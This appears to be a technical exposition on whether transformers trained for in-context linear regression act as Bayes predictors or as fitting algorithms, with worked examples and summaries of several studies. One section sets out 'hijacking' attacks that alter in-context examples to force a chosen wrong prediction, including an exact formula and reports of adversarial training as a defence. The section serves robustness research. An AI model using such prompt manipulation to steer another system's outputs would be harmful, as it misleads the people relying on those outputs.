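### A query that separates ridge regression from a gradient step

Suppose the inputs have two dimensions, λ = 1, and a prompt contains the input (1, 0.25) with label 1.25 and the input (1, −0.25) with label 0.75, each twice. XᵀX is then diagonal, with eigenvalues 4 and 0.25, and least squares gives a weight of 1 in both directions. Ridge regression gives weights of 4/5 = 0.8 and 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. One gradient step of size 0.2 on the summed loss, starting from zero, gives 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

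| Method | First weight | Second weight | Answer to query (1.41, 0) | Answer to query (0, 1.41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.13 | 0.28 |
| One gradient step | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.13 | 0.07 |

Ridge regression and the gradient step make identical predictions for any query along the first direction. Their weight vectors differ by (0, 0.15), so a query along the second direction separates them best. A query along (0.2, 0.8) best separates ridge regression from least squares.

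Choosing the query matters more in higher dimensions. A standard Gaussian query in d dimensions has a length of about √d, and the squared gap between the two predictions, averaged over such queries, is the squared length of ŵ_A − ŵ_B. A query of length √d that points along ŵ_A − ŵ_B makes the squared gap d times larger than this average. In 20 dimensions, a squared gap too small to distinguish from the network's ordinary errors can therefore become 20 times larger.

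The formulas make the gap proportional to the query's length, but training hardly constrains the network's answers to queries much longer than the training inputs. A wrong answer to such a query may only mean that the network's layers distort large numbers. About 95% of standard Gaussian queries in 20 dimensions have lengths between 3.1 and 5.8, and a query in that range can point in any direction, because a standard Gaussian has no preferred direction. If the training inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the tester should multiply the difference by the inputs' covariance, which gives the largest gap among equally typical queries.

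Random sampling also produces examples like those in this prompt. With four standard Gaussian inputs in two dimensions, the smaller eigenvalue of XᵀX is 0.25 or less in about 7% of prompts.

The methods in the table ignore any direction in which the examples do not vary, so they predict zero for a query orthogonal to every input. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* derives the same result for its one-layer linear network and reports that Garg and colleagues had observed it in full transformers.

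For a query along a direction missing from the examples, the Bayes predictor also predicts zero if the weights are independent with mean zero, but not if the training tasks link the weights to one another. Suppose the two weights are always equal, with mean zero and variance 1, and the noise variance is 1. The examples vary only along the first direction, with a sum of squares of 4 and a least-squares weight of 1. The Bayes estimate is then 0.8 for both weights, while minimum-norm least squares sets the second weight to zero. A gradient step preconditioned by a trained matrix could learn the link too, so a query along the second direction separates the Bayes predictor only from procedures whose constants don't depend on the training tasks.

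### Confining training to half of the directions

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, removed some directions from training. They trained 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers for 500,000 steps on 20-dimensional regression problems with 40 noiseless examples. They split the 20 dimensions at random into two orthogonal 10-dimensional subspaces. In one experiment, they projected every training input onto the first subspace. In the other, they projected the regression weight vectors instead. They then tested both networks on the subspace left out of training, and also tested the input-restricted network on all 20 dimensions.

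The networks did well on the training subspace and much worse outside it. Hill and colleagues also blended the two subspaces, multiplying the part of each input in the training subspace by t and the part outside it by 1 − t. The error rose gradually as t fell from 1 to 0, and they found nearly the same pattern when they blended weight vectors. Least squares handles all these prompts once it has enough examples, so the results rule out the hypothesis that the networks run least squares on every prompt.

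What they imply for the Bayesian explanation depends on whether training restricted the weights or the inputs:

| Training restriction | Test prompts | Least squares | Bayes predictor for the training distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Familiar weights | Exact from 20 examples | Exact from 10 examples |
| Weights | Unseen weight directions | Exact from 20 examples | Fails at every length |
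| Inputs | Familiar inputs | Exact from 10 examples | Exact from 10 examples |
| Inputs | Unseen input directions | Exact from 10 examples | Not determined |
| Inputs | All 20 input directions | Exact from 20 examples | Not determined |

### Unseen weight directions

If the training weights always lie in one 10-dimensional subspace, only the part of each input in that subspace affects the label. The Bayes predictor can discard the rest of the input and run least squares within the subspace, which needs only 10 examples. With 10 examples, ordinary least squares in the full 20 dimensions misses half of the squared length of the weight vector on average. The two methods therefore make different predictions on ordinary training prompts, so a test can use those prompts and avoid assumptions about unfamiliar ones.

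Hill and colleagues ran a version of this test with weight subspaces of 5, 10 and 15 dimensions. On familiar tasks, the error levelled off when the number of examples reached the dimension of the subspace. This favours the Bayesian explanation over generic least squares, because it requires information about the subspace the training weights came from. It also counts against a single preconditioned gradient step, whose error would not level off at that point. With weights in 10 dimensions, the best such step leaves a normalised error of 11/(n + 11) after n examples, which is 0.52 with 10 examples and 0.22 with 40.

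On tasks from the other subspace, the Bayes predictor should fail, because its prior gives these weight vectors no probability and its estimate always stays in the training subspace. Without label noise, no training task fits more than 10 of these examples, so the posterior is undefined once there are more. If the prior allows a tiny amount of noise, the predictor becomes least squares on the inputs projected onto the training subspace. With 40 examples, its expected squared error is about 13.4, compared with 10 for always predicting zero. At around 10 examples the error should be far larger, because the predictor then fits 10 coefficients to about 10 labels that are unrelated to the projected inputs.

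Hill and colleagues report errors for this shift but do not compare the network with least squares on projected inputs. That comparison would show whether the network fails as the Bayesian explanation predicts. In a related check, they recovered the weight vectors implied by a weight-restricted network's answers. These had an average length of 0.35 inside the training subspace and 0.04 outside it. For a Bayes predictor, the length outside would be exactly zero. The 0.35 figure is puzzling because a typical training weight vector has a length of about 3.1, and they do not state which tasks produced these prompts.

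A gradient step with trained constants would also fail on unseen weight directions, as the linear-attention layer trained on fewer tasks than dimensions does. Plain gradient descent with a single step size would do equally well on both subspaces, so the result is evidence against it. Hill and colleagues conclude that least squares, gradient descent and similar rules cannot explain how the networks generalise, but for gradient descent this holds only when its constants do not depend on the training tasks.

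### Unseen input directions

When training restricts the inputs, the labels give no information about the weights in the other 10 directions. The training distribution therefore does not determine what a Bayes predictor should output on the new inputs, as in the earlier example with inputs of ±1.

Even so, there are only two cases to consider if the prior on the unseen weights is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. If that variance is above zero, the Bayes predictor recovers the weights exactly from 20 noiseless examples, as least squares does. If it is zero, the Bayes predictor is least squares on the inputs projected onto the training subspace. Hill and colleagues included both ordinary and projected least squares in their blending experiment, and the network's error matched neither. They used the projected version to show that the network was not just running least squares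 on the part of each input inside the training subspace, but this comparison also excludes the Bayes predictor for a prior that sets the weights outside that subspace to zero.

The failure may come from the learned embedding matrix, which a transformer applies to each input first. After a short curriculum at the start of training, every input lies in the training subspace, so gradient descent no longer adjusts how this matrix maps the other directions. Inputs from those directions then reach the later layers through nearly untrained weights, and any procedure in those layers would fail on them. The untrained position encodings discussed earlier cause a similar problem.

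One way to avoid this would be to train on prompts whose inputs all lie in one of the two subspaces, with half the prompts from each, and then test on prompts whose inputs vary in all 20 directions. This would train the embedding in every direction, so only the combination of directions within a prompt would be new. With Gaussian weights and 20 noiseless examples, least squares and the Bayes predictor would both be exact, so a failure would be evidence against both.

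Hill and colleagues also trained an input-restricted network on noisy labels, and it too performed poorly on unseen input directions. Label noise cannot help, because the new inputs still have zero probability in training. A network trained on noisy labels without subspace restrictions performed about as well as ridge regression on noiseless prompts, and worse than least squares or a network trained without noise. This agrees with the earlier evidence that networks keep a penalty suited to their training noise.

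### What familiar prompts look like inside the network

Hill and colleagues looked for an internal sign that a prompt is unfamiliar. For each prompt, they collected the last-layer activations at all 41 input positions into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. On familiar prompts, two directions dominated and stayed almost the same from prompt to prompt. On prompts from the unseen input directions, the singular values were larger and fell off more slowly, and the leading directions changed from prompt to prompt.

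They used this pattern, which they call a spectral signature, to build a detector that checks whether a prompt's two leading directions line up with the standard two as closely as they do on most familiar prompts. For the input-restricted network, 94% of familiar prompts passed, compared with 19% of prompts from the other subspace. For a network trained on all 20 dimensions, the pass rates were 91% and 93%, so the pattern depends on training, not on a difference between the two subspaces.

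The two directions account for most of the prediction. When Hill and colleagues kept only those parts of the activations, the mean squared change in predictions was 0.195 for the restricted network and 0.09 for the unrestricted one, compared with label variances of about 10 and 20. Prompts with a stronger signature also had lower error, but that correlation pools familiar and unfamiliar prompts, so it may mostly reflect the difference between the two groups and be of little use for predicting which familiar prompts will have high error.

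A Bayes predictor and a fitting algorithm could both produce the signature, so it favours neither explanation. It could still be a useful control for other tests. If the network matches neither of two methods on prompts designed to separate them, but the signature persists, damaged activations are a less likely cause of the mismatch. If the signature disappears on such prompts, the network's answers to them are weak evidence about the procedure it uses on ordinary prompts. Hill and colleagues caution that reliable thresholds need more work.

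### Changing the spread of the inputs

A milder shift keeps every direction but changes how much the inputs vary. The likelihood of a task depends on the labels given the inputs, not on how the inputs were drawn, so the Bayes predictor for Gaussian weights uses the same formula for every input distribution. With 20 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions, this predictor is least squares at every input scale.

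*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* shows that, with long prompts, its one-layer linear network makes predictions close to x·w for any weight vector w, even when the labels are noisy or the query comes from a different distribution than the examples. The network fails when the examples' inputs have a different covariance than in training.

Training on varied inputs does not fix this. In one case, each direction's variance is drawn afresh for each prompt from an exponential distribution with mean 1. With very long prompts in training and testing, the trained network multiplies the weight in a direction of variance v by v/3. The resulting weight is correct at v = 3, a third of the correct size at v = 1 and twice the correct size at v = 6. Even with unlimited examples, the network's expected squared error is a third of that from always predicting zero, while least squares and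 the Bayes predictor make no error. The network's error remains because it uses the same fixed matrix for every prompt.

The study also trained GPT-2-style transformers in 20 dimensions, some on inputs with variance 1 in all directions and some on inputs with the exponential variances. Those trained on variance 1 did well on prompts with exponential variances. On these prompts, a single gradient step tuned to variance 1 would multiply each weight by the input variance v in its direction, which gives three times the error of always answering zero. The transformers must therefore adjust to the inputs in each prompt.

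When the study multiplied the exponential variances by 4 or 9, the transformers trained on fixed variances failed. Those trained on exponential variances did better but still fell short of least squares at a factor of 9. At that factor, an input has an average squared length of 180, compared with 20 in fixed-variance training. A standard Gaussian input is practically never that long, so the fixed-variance transformers had no training on such inputs.

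Hill and colleagues found the same dependence on training when they rescaled all the inputs by factors from 0.5 to 10. The error of least squares and ridge regression hardly changed, but the error of transformers trained at one scale grew rapidly as the inputs moved away from that scale. Training on scales of 1, 2 and 3 substantially reduced this growth. Both explanations predict the same answer, and these results are further evidence that such transformers approximate it only over the range that training covers.

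### Altering one example to force an answer

A tester can also search for a prompt that makes a method fail in a chosen way. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies hijacking attacks, in which an attacker changes one or more examples so that the network gives a particular wrong answer to an unchanged query.

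They proved that an attacker can force any answer from a trained one-layer linear transformer by changing a single example, and that changing only its input or only its label is enough. The proof follows from the network's formula. With M examples and a learned matrix W, the answer to the query x is

ŷ = (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀWx.

Each example adds one term to the sum. To get the answer y_bad by changing the first label, the attacker sets the sum equal to M·y_bad and solves for that label:

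y₁ = (M·y_bad − Σᵢ₌₂ yᵢ xᵢᵀWx) / (x₁ᵀWx).

With Gaussian inputs the denominator is almost never zero. The same equation can be solved for the input x₁ if its label isn't zero.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the gradient step has size 0.2 and λ = 1. Suppose all four examples have an input and a label of 1, and the query is 1. An attacker who wants the gradient step to answer 5 can change either one label or one input to 22:

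| Prompt | One gradient step | Ridge regression | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| One label changed to 22 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 6.25 |
| One input changed to 22 | 5.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One input changed to 2 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The label attack works equally well on ridge regression, which is the Bayes predictor here. A Bayes predictor discounts an unusual label only if its noise model allows for outliers. The input attack fails on ridge regression and least squares because a large input also makes XᵀX large. A less extreme input of 2 also separates the gradient step from these two methods.

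Changing one input also gives an attacker much less control over least squares than over the linear network. A very long input with an ordinary label makes least squares fit a weight close to zero along that input's direction, so such an input can only remove one direction from the weight vector w. With many examples and equally scaled inputs, this limits the prediction for a query x to between about (w·x − ‖w‖‖x‖)/2 and (w·x + ‖w‖‖x‖)/2. In 20 dimensions, a typical range extends about 10 on either side of half the correct answer, so an attacker can't force a prediction of 100 from least squares but can from the one-step network.

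### Attacks on full transformers

Anwar and colleagues attacked GPT-2-style networks trained on noiseless regression problems with 20 dimensions and 40 examples. No formula gives the attack, so they used gradient descent to find changes to the chosen examples. Changing one input was enough to bring the network's answer close to the attacker's target, but attacks on labels generally had to change several. More layers did not make the networks consistently more robust. Longer prompts made them more robust when the number of altered examples was fixed, but not when the proportion was fixed.

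Single-label attacks on least squares were also much less successful than single-input attacks. This was a limit of the search, because least squares predictions are linear in the labels and changing one label can produce any answer. For these prompts, a label's coefficient in the prediction is typically about 0.16. At that coefficient, the search's 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 close only about 40% of the gap to the target under a squared-error objective. A failed attack can therefore reflect a weak search, and a tester who has a formula for the predictor should compute the attack exactly.

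Training on attacked prompts made the networks more robust. Networks trained against attacks on three examples often resisted attacks on seven, and training against altered inputs only slightly reduced accuracy on clean prompts. Training an ordinarily trained network on attacked prompts for 100,000 more steps worked about as well as using attacked prompts from the start. This is compatible with the Bayesian explanation, since a predictor trained on prompts with corrupted examples should learn to discount those examples. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives a related result for classification, where the attacker perturbs the query instead of the examples. It proves that training on perturbed queries can produce the best robust classifier, which ordinary training cannot do even with unlimited data.

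### Whether attacks carry over between methods

An attack has the same effect on any two methods that compute the same function. If an attack works on one method but not on another, their functions differ on that prompt. Anwar and colleagues used this test to compare transformers with each other and with classical solvers.

Attacks designed for the one-layer linear network caused large errors in GPT-2-style networks but did not bring their answers close to the target. This is good evidence that the larger networks do not take a single gradient step with the linear network's constants.

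Attacks also carried over poorly between transformers and least squares. The two methods' answers differed more as the attacker's target moved further from the correct answer. When the attacker altered inputs, the answers differed more under attacks designed against the transformer than under attacks designed against least squares. Anwar and colleagues suggest that transformers have weaknesses that least squares lacks.

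The asymmetry would also appear if a network ran least squares with occasional errors, because a search against the network would look for prompts where those errors are large and a search against least squares would not. The asymmetry mostly disappeared for label attacks, except in the 12- and 16-layer networks, and the 16-layer network behaved anomalously throughout.

Anwar and colleagues also compared networks with the same architecture but different random seeds. Attacks on one network transferred well to another when both had three or six layers, but less well as the networks got larger, even though the networks performed similarly on ordinary prompts. The researchers suggest that large transformers may learn different algorithms from different seeds, but acknowledge that their comparison cannot distinguish different algorithms from different implementations of one algorithm. The networks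 might instead run the same procedure but distort unfamiliar prompts in different ways.

An attack that transfers between two methods is also limited evidence that they use the same procedure. In the one-dimensional table, the label attack has the same effect on ridge regression and the gradient step, although ridge regression solves an equation for the weight and the gradient step updates it once. An attack can transfer because the methods share a weakness, such as predictions that are linear in the labels, or because they learned similar functions from the same data.

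The prompts in these experiments pose a further problem for the Bayesian explanation. When a prompt has more noiseless examples than dimensions, altering one almost always leaves a set that no weight vector fits, so the posterior is undefined. With at most 20 examples in 20 dimensions, some weight vector still fits the altered prompt, so the Bayes predictor is defined and equals minimum-norm least squares. A tester could attack prompts of that length, keeping the altered input and label to ordinary sizes, and search for the alteration that most separates minimum-norm least squares from a gradient-based rival. The tester could then compare the network's answer with both.

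## Testing the stated uncertainty instead of the prediction

Most of the networks so far output a single number for y, because squared-error training only requires them to predict the average. A network can instead output a probability for each of many narrow ranges of y, called bins. It is then trained on the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bin containing the true y. The exact Bayesian distribution has the lowest possible expected log loss, so the Bayesian explanation predicts a whole distribution for every prompt. Plain least squares and gradient descent produce only a weight vector, which gives a single prediction of y.

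### How wide the Bayesian answer should be

In the derivation of ridge regression, the log-probability of w given the examples was quadratic in w. With one input dimension and s the sum of squared inputs, its w² term is −(s/σ² + 1/τ²)w²/2. A Gaussian with variance v has −w²/(2v) in that place, so w has variance 1/(s/σ² + 1/τ²), which equals σ²/(s + σ²/τ²). The query's label is wx plus fresh noise. Uncertainty about w contributes x² times its variance, and the noise adds σ²:

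Var(y | prompt, x) = σ² + x²σ²/(s + σ²/τ²).

With σ² = τ² = 1 and s = 4, the predictive variance is 1 + x²/5, which is 1.2 at x = 1 and 2.8 at x = 3.

The labels do not appear in the formula, so if every training prompt has the same noise level, the labels (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, −2, 4, −2) from the earlier example give the same predictive variance, although the second set is far more scattered. If the training noise variance is instead 1 or 4 with equal probability, the predictive variance depends on the scatter. At x = 1, it is 1.55 for the first set and 4.5 for the second.

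Whole predicted distributions can also separate priors that give identical point predictions. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) compare a Gaussian prior with a spike-and-slab prior, under which a weight can be exactly zero, on a single example with input (1, 1) and label 1. After seeing it, both priors give an average weight vector of (0.5, 0.5), so both predict 0 for the query (1, −1). The Gaussian prior gives a distribution with one peak. The spike-and-slab prior gives two peaks, because either weight alone may explain the example, and the answer is positive in one case and negative in the other.

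### Comparing whole distributions on ordinary prompts

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, made this comparison for regression with standard Gaussian weights in three dimensions, six examples and noise variance 0.25. Their transformer had four layers and 857,000 parameters, and it output probabilities for 41 bins between −5 and 5. Its KL divergence from the exact answer, which would be zero only if the two distributions matched, was 0.034 nats (units based on natural logarithms). A multilayer perceptron of similar size reached 0.22.

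An error of 0.034 nats corresponds to a centre that is off by about a quarter of a standard deviation, if the whole error is in the centre, or to a variance that is wrong by a factor of roughly 1.4, if it is all in the width. By a Gaussian calculation that ignores the bins, the best model with the exact Bayesian mean but the same spread on every prompt would have an error of 0.04 to 0.07 nats, depending on the direction of the divergence. The transformer's error is smaller, so it probably adjusts its spread to the prompt, but the difference is slight.

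The perceptron's result suggests that perceptrons can do in-context regression. A network that ignored the examples would be at least 0.8 nats from the exact answer. This perceptron came closer than that, so it did learn to use the examples, though much less well than the transformer.

Agarwal and colleagues drew their regression queries from the training input distribution. They tested sequences longer than those in training for hidden Markov models but not for regression. The regression result is therefore good evidence that the network matches the Bayes predictor's spread on prompts like those in training, but it doesn't show whether the match holds on other prompts.

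*Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* trained transformers to output a mean and a standard deviation on tasks that differed in both weights and noise level. On prompts like those in training, both outputs came close to the Bayes-optimal ones. The study also computed standard deviations for ridge regression and least squares from their residuals on the prompt. With fewer examples than dimensions, least squares fits even noisy labels exactly, so it leaves no residuals to estimate uncertainty from. The Bayes predictor's standard deviation is largest on those prompts, so a good estimate there has to come partly from the training distribution. On shifted tasks, the study found that the transformers did not necessarily behave like Bayesian inference.

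### The martingale test

If a network outputs a distribution over labels, a tester can draw a new input, sample a label for it from that distribution, and append the pair to the prompt as if it were real. Adding one such pair may change a Bayes predictor's answer to a fixed query, but the average answer over all the samples it could have drawn equals the original answer. This equality, called the martingale property, holds because samples from the predictor's own distribution contain no new information about the task.

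In the running example, where four examples each have input 1 and label 1, the Bayes estimate is 4/5 = 0.8. A label y sampled at x = 1 has mean 0.8 and variance 1.2, and adding it to the context changes the estimate to (4 + y)/6. A sample of 2 raises the estimate to 1, but the average estimate over all possible samples is still 4.8/6 = 0.8. The total variance also stays the same. After one sample, the predictive variance at x = 1 is 1.167 and the variance of the estimate across samples is 0.033, which add up to the original 1.2.

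The averaged gradient step, which keeps 0.8 of the mean label, fails this test. One sampled example with mean 0.8 lowers its average estimate to 0.8 × 4.8/5 = 0.77, and further samples push it towards zero. A power posterior drifts in the same way here, because it also keeps 0.8 at every length. Least squares passes on the mean, since a sampled label with mean 1 leaves its average estimate at 1. But if its predictions have a constant variance of 1, it fails on the spread, because the sample moves the estimate with a variance of 1/25 and the averaged distribution therefore has variance 1.04. The test should check the spread as well as the mean.

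Every Bayes predictor passes this test, whatever its prior. A failure therefore rules out all priors at once, but the test cannot distinguish ridge regression from the finite-task predictor.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the idea to language models, whose priors are unknown. They tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4 on three kinds of artificial data: coin flips, Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and short texts about patients with or without a symptom and a disease. They had each model continue the data many times, then checked whether the average of the sampled values drifted and whether later changes correlated with earlier values. They compared both quantities with the range that a reference Bayesian model produces under the same sampling procedure.

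With 50 observed and 25 sampled coin flips, most models stayed within the range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Models left the range more often with 100 sampled flips. On Gaussian numbers, with 100 observed and 50 sampled, every model except GPT-3.5 departed clearly from the range, as did both models tested on the patient texts. In another coin-flip test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian model's as data accumulated.

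Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their evidence is strongest on shorter continuations, because small errors build up over longer ones. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. They therefore limited most of their tests to short continuations.

The same procedure works for regression, with freshly drawn inputs and a fixed query. The result for language models does not carry over, because those models learned from text, in which order usually matters. A regression network trains only on prompts whose examples could come in any order, so its ideal answer has the martingale property exactly. The lengthened prompt also has to stay within the range of lengths used in training, or the test will pick up the length effects described earlier.

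*The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* reports a first check on networks of this kind. Their average standard deviation fell slightly over the first few sampled steps and then stabilised, which the paper calls a mild violation. How mild it is depends on what was averaged. Only a fall in the spread of the averaged distribution is a violation, because a Bayes predictor's spread within each continuation also falls, as in the step from 1.2 to 1.167 above.

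### Recovering the prior by predictive Monte Carlo

Longer continuations can show which prior a network uses. Suppose the training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1 and the network computes the finite-task Bayes predictor. With no examples, its average prediction is zero, like that of ridge regression. Each label it samples makes one of the tasks more probable, and later labels tend to follow that task. After many steps, a line fitted to the sampled pairs has a slope close to 1 or −1. If the network used a Gaussian prior, the slopes would follow a bell curve across repeated runs.

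Aswadi and colleagues apply this method, predictive Monte Carlo, to trained transformers:

1. Start from an empty prompt to sample the prior, or from a given prompt to sample the posterior.
2. Draw an input, sample its label from the network, append the pair, and repeat.
3. Fit least squares to the completed sequence, and record the weights as one sample.
4. Repeat from the start to build up a distribution of weight vectors.

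The justification is de Finetti's theorem. If a process generates an endless sequence of examples whose probability doesn't depend on their order, it behaves as if it first drew a task and then generated each example independently from that task. An observer could identify the task from a long enough sequence.

Their regression problems had eight dimensions, standard Gaussian weights and noise variance 0.25, and each training sequence contained 64 pairs. They trained one two-layer network for each number of training tasks M, from 1 to 65,536 in powers of two. Each continuation added 56 sampled pairs. They used 3,000 continuations to recover the prior. To recover posteriors, they used 50 prompts of eight pairs each, with 100 continuations per prompt.

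With M = 8 training tasks, the recovered prior matched those tasks rather than the Gaussian they came from. On a prompt from one of those tasks, the recovered posterior closely matched the finite-task posterior. On a prompt from a new task, it matched neither the finite-task posterior nor the Gaussian one, whose mean is ridge regression. As M increased, the recovered posterior moved from the finite-task posterior towards the Gaussian one on both kinds of prompt. With M = 32, it first approached the Gaussian posterior during training and later moved to the finite-task one. Earlier studies found the switch with task diversity and the fading of ridge-like answers in average predictions, and these results show both in distributions over weights.

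The agreement at M = 8 is strong evidence, because a faulty method would be unlikely to recover eight particular weight vectors. The mismatch on new tasks is harder to interpret. The network may follow some other posterior there, or its samples may not come from any posterior, in which case the fitted weights would not be posterior samples. Aswadi and colleagues say they do not know which is true, and they did not check the conditions that the method requires. The martingale property is one sufficient condition, so testing for it on the same prompts would help. A prompt from a new task followed by the network's own samples is also unlike anything in training.

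For long task lists, the recovered prior is nearly as far from the Gaussian as from the list, because the list and the Gaussian are close to each other. The distance from each recovered weight vector to the nearest training task could still distinguish them. With 56 pairs, least squares recovers the eight weights to within a distance of about 0.2. If the network used its list of 32,768 tasks as the prior, almost every recovered vector would be about 0.2 from a training task. If it used the Gaussian, the nearest training task would typically be about 0.95 away.

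Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, trained a transformer on pairs of datasets and parameters to sample from the posterior over the parameters of statistical models, including generalised linear models. Its samples were very similar to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard but slower method. This shows that a transformer can represent a posterior over weights when trained to do so, but not that a network trained only to predict y does the same.

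### Error bars attached to an algorithm

One objection to all these tests is that an algorithm can produce an error bar too. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) shows how. The Bayes predictor's variance equals the variance before any examples, minus a reduction. When the weights have variance 1, the reduction is what ridge regression would predict for the query x if each label yᵢ were replaced by xᵢ·x. In the running example, for a query of 3, all four labels become 3. Ridge regression then gives a slope of 2.4 and a prediction of 7.2, so the variance is 1 + 9 − 7.2 = 2.8, as before.

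The same iterative solver can compute both the mean and the spread. Kang and colleagues prove that attention layers can run both computations in parallel, with error that shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, and that a small network after them can convert the results into a binned distribution. The proof uses weights they constructed, but it means that finding a Bayesian spread on ordinary prompts does not rule out a gradient-type procedure.

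Good calibration on average is even weaker evidence. Suppose queries are 1 or 3 equally often, so that the correct variances are 1.2 and 2.8. An algorithm that always reports a variance of 2 gives 95% intervals that contain the true label 94.5% of the time, because they are too wide at x = 1 and too narrow at x = 3. The tester has to compare spreads for each kind of prompt and query separately. The table gives the variance that four methods report when σ² = τ² = 1, with settings fixed on the prompts in its first row:

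| Prompt and query | Bayes predictor | One fixed spread | Least squares with its standard error | One gradient step, summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 inputs of ±1, query 1 (training) | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 4 inputs of ±1, query 3 | 2.80 | 1.20 | 3.25 | 2.80 |
| 8 inputs of ±1, query 1 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.40 |
| 4 inputs of ±0.5, query 1 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

The last column uses one step of size 0.2 for both the mean and the reduction in variance. With eight examples, the predicted variance is 0.4, which is below the noise variance of 1. A Bayes predictor that knows the noise level never predicts a variance below it, so such a prediction is a clear sign of a solver whose step no longer suits the prompt. Kang and colleagues found a related failure in trained networks. Networks with unnormalised attention weights failed at sample sizes outside the training range,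 while those with normalised weights remained stable.

The methods are easiest to tell apart when there are few examples. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) compared transformers' predictive distributions with the Bayesian one and with a plug-in version that treats the best-fitting parameters as certain. The transformers' distributions were closer to the Bayesian one, by a margin that was largest with few examples and vanished as the Bayesian and plug-in distributions converged. They also point out that a transformer's answer often depends on the order of the examples, while an exact posterior does not. Averaging a network's distributions over several orders before the comparison removes this source of error.

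Another test is to change the labels while keeping the inputs fixed. An error bar based on residuals grows as the labels scatter more widely around the fit, while the Bayesian spread stays the same if training used Gaussian weights and a single noise level.

The two explanations differ most sharply when the prior isn't Gaussian, and this can be tested on prompts like those seen in training. Suppose the tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, training includes queries of 3, and the examples are four inputs of 1 with labels 1, −1, 1 and −1. The labels cancel, so both tasks remain equally probable. For a query of 3, the Bayes predictor gives a distribution with humps at 3 and −3 and almost nothing between them. Ridge regression with a Gaussian error bar has the same mean, 0, but its distribution has a single hump there, where the true label almost never falls. If a network's distribution has two humps,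 the network must be weighing both tasks, because a procedure that returns one weight vector and a Gaussian width can't produce that distribution.

An algorithm could still produce the two humps by fitting each task and combining the fits according to their probabilities, but it would then compute the same function as the Bayes predictor.
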